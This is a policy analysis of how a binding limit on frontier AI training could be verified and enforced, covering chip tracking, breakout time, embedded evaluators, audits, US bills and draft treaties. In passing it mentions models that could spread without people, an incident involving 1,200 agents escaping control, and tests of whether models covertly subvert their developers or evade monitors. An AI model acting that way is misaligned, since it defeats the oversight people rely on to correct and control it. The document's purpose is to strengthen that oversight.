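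Some measures would be much less coercive. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to a voluntary ban on certain genetic experiments. In the 1990s, the US government funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists, and governments could similarly pay AI researchers to move to other fields. Such measures depend on willing participants, and would do little about AI systems that can do the research themselves. Monitoring those systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But software is easy to copy, and a copy could do research on hidden chips without human colleagues who might report it.

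### Losses of control that would be hard to reverse

Governments that see no need for a limit today may still want to be able to impose one later. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, examines 15 developments that could take this option away and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient algorithms; new training methods and greater use of inference; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of models that can operate and spread without people |
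| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; effective distributed training; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes, such as a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

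The worst losses involve information, because nobody can prove they have deleted every copy. The weights of the leading freely available models take up about a terabyte and fit on a single hard drive, and developers save many copies during training. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so governments could never be sure they had found every cluster capable of running a dangerous model.

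In an ordinary market, missing chips matter less over time. Epoch AI found that developers typically stop using a leading chip for frontier models about four years after its release, because newer chips are so much better. Under a limit, hidden chips would stay useful for longer, because the frontier would stand still and better algorithms would let the same chips do more each year.

Barnett warns that there may be no visible point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can tell in advance which model will be able to build a dangerous successor. He therefore wants governments to take several steps, none of which would halt AI development: start tracking chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, watch AI capabilities more closely, and begin talks between the United States and China.

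This is a strong argument for a chip registry, which costs fairly little and which governments could abandon if they never needed it. It is a weaker argument for a halt or a broad research ban, because "it may soon be too late" would have been just as hard to disprove in 2023. Some of the cheaper steps also have side effects. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and giving them remote access to large data centres instead. This would make the chips easier to track but increase the power of the few companies that already own most of them.

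### How much warning a breach would give

Finding a violator is useful only if governments still have time to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed around breakout time, the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb, and aimed to keep Iran's at a year or more. An agreement on AI could aim for a similar margin, and a higher limit on training would make it smaller.

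Suppose a system becomes dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP, and a government expels the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s. If the limit was 10²⁴ FLOP, the government has to do almost the whole training run, which takes about nine and a half months. With a limit of 5 × 10²⁶, it may already own a legal model trained with half the compute it needs, and could finish in less than five months. With a limit of 9 × 10²⁶, it would need one month.

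A higher limit also leaves less room for better algorithms. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, the number of years until a legal run can produce a dangerous system is:

years = log(dangerous computation ÷ permitted computation) ÷ log(g)

With tenfold yearly gains, this is three years for a limit of 10²⁴ and less than four months for a limit of 5 × 10²⁶. Regulators could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but they would have to notice each improvement in time, including any that a secret project kept to itself.

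Even under a very low limit, a violator could start from an existing model trained with far more computation, since governments could not be sure of deleting every copy. Forecasts of AI progress are also so uncertain that a government wanting at least one year of warning might have to plan for two or three.

Breaches of a low limit are also harder to detect. A run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1,000 chips about a month, and a site of that size looks much like a hospital from above. But the danger point in this example is a thousand times higher, and the same chips would need 79 years to reach it with today's algorithms. Inspectors could therefore miss some small breaches and still prevent a dangerous run, as long as they found the violator before it gathered many more chips or learned to train much more efficiently.

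## Who would do the checking, and how independent could they be?

Checking data centres and searching for hidden chips requires inspectors whose findings others will believe. In the second half of 2026, AI companies began to let outside evaluators work in their offices, which provides some evidence of how independent evaluators can be. These arrangements are all voluntary, and a binding limit would require more of them.

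### Five tests of independence

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) lists what evaluators need to work credibly inside a company: access equal to that of highly privileged employees, full editorial control, protection from retaliation, and no payment that depends on the findings. Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic lists similar conditions: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish.

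Neither list obliges anybody to act on a bad report. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit, thinks this is a serious gap. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her view that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Adding her point to the two lists gives five tests for any inspector:

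1. They can see the records, systems and staff they need, including ones the company would rather not show them.
2. They have the expertise to understand what they see, and enough people to get through it.
3. Their income does not depend on pleasing the company.
4. They can publish their findings without the company's permission.
5. Somebody with power over the company has to act on those findings.

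### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. The tests also reveal little about how a company uses a model internally or whether its monitors cover every use. Embedded evaluators can examine both. In his September essay, Amodei also wanted them to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, which is close to the checking that a limit on training would require.

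In October Anthropic became the first AI developer to give outside evaluators roughly the same internal access as its own risk-assessment teams. It also gave the evaluators, six employees of the nonprofit METR, computers and office space. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

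METR had already assessed five redactions in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. METR (2026) concluded that publishing the redacted passages would have had drawbacks for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. It also suggested a more accurate label for one of them. This is reassuring, but readers cannot check METR's conclusion because they cannot see the passages.

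The exclusion of model architecture could make a limit on training harder to verify. Pretraining takes about six operations per weight for each token of data, so an evaluator who knows the size of a model and its data set can estimate the computation used. For example, a trillion weights and 60 trillion tokens give 6 × 10¹² × 6 × 10¹³, or 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If "architecture" includes the number of weights, METR would have to rely on records of how many chips ran and for how long, without this estimate to check them against.

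OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September, but the agreements that followed were narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four assessors, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The table draws on the terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

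| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | An important restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
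| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, including during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, according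 to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors could therefore learn a great deal about OpenAI's models without knowing whether the company had kept to a cap on training.

Inspectors also need employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, thezvi thinks they could make other employees more cautious.

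The right to publish was hard to negotiate. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Both worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. But some trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models, are also evidence about risk.

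Even an evaluator working under good terms may hold back. METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits whose researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI's feedback had not led them to remove anything important to their conclusions. But they also said that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about this.

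That investigation also shows how quickly a small team can run out of time. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI, or about 144 working hours in total, which is about seven minutes for each of the 1,200 agents. Mother Jones reports that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If inspectors have to rely on AI systems, they also need a way to check those systems' work.

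### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and the regulator can order it to change its practices and penalise it if it refuses. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and if Anthropic ignored a warning, METR could do little except publish it.

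Bank supervisors also assign more people than METR does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents, and calls the arrangement a pilot.

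A regulator may also fail to act on what it finds. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the US Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had noticed weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. A law creating AI inspectors would therefore need to specify what must happen after a bad finding, and how soon.

Courts are currently one of the few places where an AI company can face consequences. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and the prospect of one may give a company another reason to limit what evaluators can publish.

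### Auditors and levels of assurance

An auditor checks a company's claims and compares its practices with a standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on the company's information | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
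| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on the company's word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The lower levels may be enough for a company that is honest but makes mistakes. A binding limit also has to work when a company lies, which seems to call for AAL-4. But an auditor checking the limit would have a much narrower job than in a full audit, because they would only have to establish how much computation the company used, not judge its safety culture or its defences against hackers. Physical checks on chips might therefore rule out deception about computation well before auditors can rule out deception about everything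 else.

Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Suppose one auditor in five would overlook a particular violation. A company has a 20 per cent chance of getting a lenient auditor if a regulator assigns one at random, but if the company can approach five and choose among them, the chance that at least one is lenient rises to about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵).

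To keep auditors honest, the paper proposes a body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies, that could withdraw their accreditation. It also suggests that audit findings should expire when the facts behind them change. A finding about a training run could be out of date within days if the company started another run.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require the most advanced developers to host embedded evaluators. Bills before Congress would license verification bodies nationally.

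### Shared money and staff

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both laws, warns that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Anthropic, for example, pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though it has said pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Under pooled funding, every developer would pay into a common fund and an outside body would choose the evaluators. The industry would still pay for evaluations, but no company could punish an evaluator by cancelling its contract.

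Donations are another source of funding. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But donors can also have ties to AI companies. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, for which the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive. A government choosing an inspector for Anthropic would have to consider these ties, though they don't show that anyone has influenced METR's findings.

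A company might also later hire its evaluators or buy their firm. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire is said to have turned the idea down. Goodfire later became one of OpenAI's assessors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. Several contributors to their paper work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get more work if such audits became common.

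A strict ban on such ties would leave few inspectors, because most people who understand frontier training learned about it at AI companies or work closely with them. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter offers a partial remedy. Each company would host several evaluation organisations and encourage them to say publicly where they disagree. This helps if the evaluators' ties differ, but less if they share the same donors.

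### Government testers

A government can pay its own testers and give them classified information about weapons or hacking. In the United States, much of this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency and called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The department intended CAISI to work with developers voluntarily rather than regulate them. CAISI therefore does well on the third test but poorly on the fifth, and its access depends on what companies agree to.

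The centre also has limited capacity. Congress allotted the institute up to $10 million in its 2024 budget. The centre may have more now, but METR raised about seven times that $10 million in half a year. Government salaries also make it hard to hire people whom AI companies would pay far more.

Government testers can challenge a company's account of its own model, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when its test put Astra and Sol in the opposite order from OpenAI's ranking. But a government may want its country's companies to beat foreign rivals, or may buy their models for its armed forces. A testing agency would be more independent if the law protected its head from dismissal and required it to publish its findings, except for real secrets.

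### Inspectors between states

A rival government would not accept the word of a domestic agency, however independent that agency was at home. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes one way to involve outsiders. Developers would notify their government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that provide large-scale computing power would check that they had done so before giving them access. The brief calls this approach technically feasible. The approach works less well when a developer owns its data centres, because that developer would be checking itself.

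Somebody would therefore have to inspect the data centres. States could create an international inspectorate, or each side could send its own inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for missiles:

| Test | International inspectorate | Each side's own inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The host may fear leaks to many countries | The host may fear spying by its main rival |
| Expertise | It has to recruit people whom all members accept | Each side can send its best experts |
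| Money | Members can withhold their contributions | The inspectors' own government pays |
| Publication | It can report to every member | A government may keep evidence secret to protect its sources |
| Action | Members have to agree on a response | The government that finds a breach can respond at once |

The last row is a particular problem for a limit on AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, can report a violator to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. If an AI inspectorate worked the same way, either of these two leading AI powers could block a response to its own violation. National inspectors avoid this problem, but smaller countries might have none and no way to judge an American accusation against China.

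An agreement can combine an international body with national inspectors, as MIRI's draft treaty does with inspectors from the United States and China. The UN brief adds the option of neutral data centres, which rival states would build and guard together.

Verification features built into chips would reduce the need for a third party whom everyone trusts. According to the brief, experts disagree widely about whether these features could work between states, with views ranging from an estimate of two years and tens of millions of dollars to the view that it can't be done. For an agreement between the United States and China that has to start soon, national inspectors working alongside a small international staff look more practical than either group alone.

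### Confirming procedures without confirming values

An evaluator can pass all five tests and still not know what a model values. Apollo Research plans to assess four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo confirmed all four, the public would have much better grounds to believe OpenAI's account of its training and monitoring, but a model could still have a dangerous disposition that this evidence did not reveal.

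An independent evaluator doesn't share the company's interest in a good result, but independence doesn't give it better testing methods. If OpenAI and Apollo are both honest, ten thousand tests without a failure put the same upper bound on a model's failure rate whichever of them runs the tests. The UN brief describes current techniques as inadequate for reliably verifying the inner workings of frontier systems to other parties.

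Supporters of embedded evaluation don't usually claim otherwise. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls embedded evaluation a complement to other kinds of oversight. Evaluators may notice when a company claims more than its evidence supports, or when a test was too easy. Apollo has promised to list in its reports the questions it could not assess, which are likely to include a model's values.

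## What law or treaty would make the limit binding?

When an inspector reports a breach, somebody needs legal authority to act on it. As of early December 2026, the main laws on frontier AI make companies disclose how they manage risks, and some require tests or audits, but none clearly lets officials stop a training run. Some bills in the US Congress would allow this, though on very different grounds. The most detailed plans for a treaty are drafts by a nonprofit.

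### The law in December 2026

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, and the European Union covers them in its AI Act:

| Law | Disclosure | Tests or audits | Power to stop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety framework; serious incidents within 15 days | No compulsory audit | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Published safety framework; serious incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit | None |
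| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Similar to the other two | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | None apparent |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation and serious incidents | The developer tests its model, and the European Commission can run its own evaluation | None clear, though the Commission can restrict sales |

The EU law has the strongest sanctions. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market. But the law exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A US executive order of June 2026 covers review before release, which also comes after training.

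Disclosure rules are fairly easy to satisfy on paper. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own, as thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The fines are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, the price of renting 100,000 H100s for five hours at $2 an hour each.

The state laws may not last in their present form. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on such laws.

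### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce stop training in an emergency. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by moving work from pretraining to post-training.

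The bill would place more duties on larger companies. Every frontier developer would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need an "independent verification organization", a private assessor with a government licence, to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. At least every six months, the assessor would report to the company and the government at the same time.

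The heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and spending tests. A company that spent $20 billion on training but sold almost nothing would need no framework, audit or assessor. This gap is odd because a company that keeps its best models for internal use may have little revenue from them.

The bill would also require the assessors to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. These include the risk that the model escapes its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Nobody can weigh the benefits and risks well without knowing more about the model's values. Each company would also choose its own assessor. To discourage leniency, the government would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the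 assessor had warned about the problem.

Officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with about 4 × 10²⁴, and the law would not cover the new model. Legislators probably wanted to spare small companies as computing became cheaper, but a law meant to contain dangerous capabilities would need to let officials lower the threshold as well as raise it.

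The emergency power works in two stages, a provisional order and then a final one. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March to stop a training run. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide the case. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order first. A final order lasts 90 days, so one issued on 15 April would expire on 14 July. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but would need a new written finding each time.

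A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $10 million a day. Over a five-month training run, the fines could total $1.5 billion, about twice the cost of renting 100,000 H100s for that time at $2 an hour each. A company might accept that price for a large lead over its rivals. Its executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for a deliberate violation.

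An order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present, so a determined Secretary might stop a training run well before any harm occurred, but a court could easily read it more narrowly. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

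At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supports the order, so a developer could continue training even if nobody could verify its model's values. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The original text would stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on AI developers. Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would keep stronger state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's version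 would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte.

Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful, because Republicans have seen how inaction hurt them.

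### Wider grounds for stopping a run

Amodei's five principles would give regulators more reasons to intervene. Three of them, on risk assessments, embedded evaluators and the waiting period for new models, would mainly produce information and delay.

The second and fifth principles would let the government stop training. Under the second, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block the release, training or internal use of any that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". According to Mynavi News in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the fifth would let the authorities stop the training or use of a model that reached a certain capability level without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

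The fifth principle comes closest to a limit based on unverified values. If the standard for a very capable model required good evidence about its values, a developer without that evidence could not continue training. But Amodei has not said what the standards would be, and the principle allows regulators to stop a training run but does not require them to. If the standard were weak, or regulators never used this power, developers would be as free as they are now.

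Other proposals in Congress use different triggers:

| Proposal | When officials could intervene | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | When a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release or internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a serious incident outside structured testing | AI systems that a company offers to others |
| Amodei's second principle | When a model poses an unacceptable risk | Training, release or internal use |
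| Amodei's fifth principle | When safeguards fall short of the standard for a model's capability | Training or use |
| Casar and Sanders's bill | No finding about a particular model needed | All training above the threshold |

The AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. Its fines are the highest, at up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill would probably not have applied to that attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill is with the House Homeland Security Committee.

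The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Casar and Sanders, comes closest to the binding limit that supporters want. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI, and a regulator would not have to prove that a particular model was dangerous. The bill is still in committee. A separate bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez targets new computing capacity, which would slow the growth of the largest training runs, but companies could keep training with the chips they already have.

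Those who support these ideas in public do not always lobby for them. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock, of the think tank LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but wrote on X that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock suggests writing a bill based on Amodei's essay and asking whether Anthropic supports it. This would be a fair test, since Amodei has promised to make passing such legislation one of his priorities.

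The leading companies also disagree about what powers an assessor should have. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a model's deployment, whereas the government could under Anthropic's June framework. The institute adds that most of the bodies and definitions OpenAI's plan depends on do not exist yet.

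### Draft treaties and the Manchester Compact

A national law cannot stop a developer in another country. The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham has not proposed a limit on training, but the independent checks could support one later if they gave outsiders access to data centres.

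MIRI's draft agreement contains a limit, which Scher and colleagues would put under an Executive Council. The council would start with the United States and China and could add other states with influence over AI. They want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Members would control exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them, and would use sanctions and visa bans against countries that refused to cooperate. If those measures failed, members would disrupt the forbidden project.

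Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads power more widely. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. It takes most decisions by simple majority, and no country has a veto. This makes it harder for a powerful country to block action against itself. It also gives powerful countries a reason not to join, because the United States and China, for example, would each have only one vote in 15 on inspections of their most valuable data centres.

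Both versions try to make membership attractive. In the 15-seat version, members could normally sell AI chips to each other under supervision, while the agency would normally refuse sales to outsiders. A member could leave only after 12 months' notice, during which it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. These exit terms are much stricter than those of the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, which lets a country leave with three months' notice and keep what it has built.

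### After a suspected breach

The 15-seat version sets out what happens when one country suspects another. Suppose that country A believes country B is training a banned model in a hidden data centre:

1. A notifies B, the head of the treaty's agency and the council. B has to acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation does not satisfy A, the council can ask for more information or order a "challenge inspection" of the site, which takes eight votes out of 15. A can also request an inspection at the start if it has credible information.
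3. B has to let the inspectors in within 24 hours of the order. In the meantime, other members can watch the site, and officials can search people and vehicles leaving it.
4. If the council finds a breach, it can require closer monitoring, make B give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions".
5. Protective actions include sabotage through cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Outside emergencies, countries have to try measures such as sanctions first.

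If the first three steps took a week, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of them. This is more than twice the treaty's limit but only about a quarter of 1 per cent of a 10²⁷ FLOP training run. A low limit therefore gives the council time to follow its procedure, if someone detects the site soon after it starts training.

The risk that B will conceal evidence is a bigger problem than the delay. Under the normal procedure, A's notice would give B five days to remove chips or wipe their memory, and searches at the site would begin only once the agency had called for an inspection. A country with good evidence would do better to ask for an inspection immediately. B could also object to the inspectors, since both sides have to approve them. The draft's remedy is to prepare lists of acceptable inspectors in advance.

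Any member with "credible evidence" of a serious breach could take necessary and proportionate protective action alone and without the council's approval, as long as it published its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. The council would review the action afterwards. The same rule would apply to countries that never joined or had left.

Scher and colleagues' version would handle a breach by the United States or China differently, because the suspected country would help run the council. They therefore support each country's own intelligence gathering as well as shared inspections. In practice, the strongest penalty for either country would probably be that the other resumed training.

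### Competition law

AI companies might prefer to avoid new laws and agree on limits among themselves, as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested in November. In the United States, they would risk violating the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to produce less, and a joint cap on training could look like an agreement to hold back better products.

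A safety motive may not protect companies that agree among themselves to cap training. An American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids led to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. A court might treat a cap on training more leniently than a ban on price competition, but few companies would want to take that risk. Agreements to share test methods or security warnings are less risky because they do not restrict what anyone produces.

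Competition law is thus an obstacle to voluntary limits but not to binding ones. If Congress sets the limit, companies only have to obey it. Congress could also exempt a supervised agreement from the Sherman Act, but officials would then have to make sure the companies did not use their meetings to fix prices or divide up customers.

### Rules that favour the largest companies

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's plan would let the leading companies write the rules and then shut others out, because they can afford "armies of lawyers" (reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). This criticism applies fairly weakly to the FRONTIER Act's costs, because the most expensive duties fall only on companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

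It applies much more strongly to a cap on training. If governments banned runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but let people keep using existing models, today's leaders would own models trained with hundreds of times more computation than any newcomer could legally use. A small company could not catch up, even with excellent lawyers. Governments could respond by regulating prices, requiring the owners to license their models to others on fair terms, or taxing the extra profits. All of this would take another set of officials, who would have to negotiate with the same few companies.

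Large companies can also use their influence to keep the rules weak. If Bullock's account of the October draft is right, the industry wanted fewer grounds for blocking models and fewer state laws. Lenient rules are at least as serious a concern as rules that are too strict for small rivals. Publishing the companies' lobbying positions and keeping stronger state laws in place would make both problems easier to notice and correct.

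### Power in the hands of officials

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. A government could use that power to punish a company that had offended it or to spare one it liked. In the framework published alongside Amodei's June essay, Anthropic itself warned against giving regulators "overly broad or heavy-handed" powers.

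As safeguards, the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to give written reasons for a final order, notify Congress within three days of issuing any order, and publish final orders with limited redactions. A company could challenge a final order in court. But apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, so an unjustified order could stop a company for 45 days. That is about as long as Anthropic's voluntary delay, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

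The choice of department also matters. The Commerce Department already runs export controls on AI chips, and its record has raised questions about industry influence. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer. Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months over suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The report does not prove favouritism, but it shows why many people would want an agency more independent of both the industry and the White House.

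A fixed limit leaves less room for favouritism than case-by-case approval. Under Casar and Sanders's bill, an official would have to establish how much computation a company had used, which is a fairly factual question. Under Amodei's second principle, the official would decide whether a risk was "unacceptable", and honest people could easily disagree about that. But the fixed limit is much harsher, since it would also stop safe training runs.

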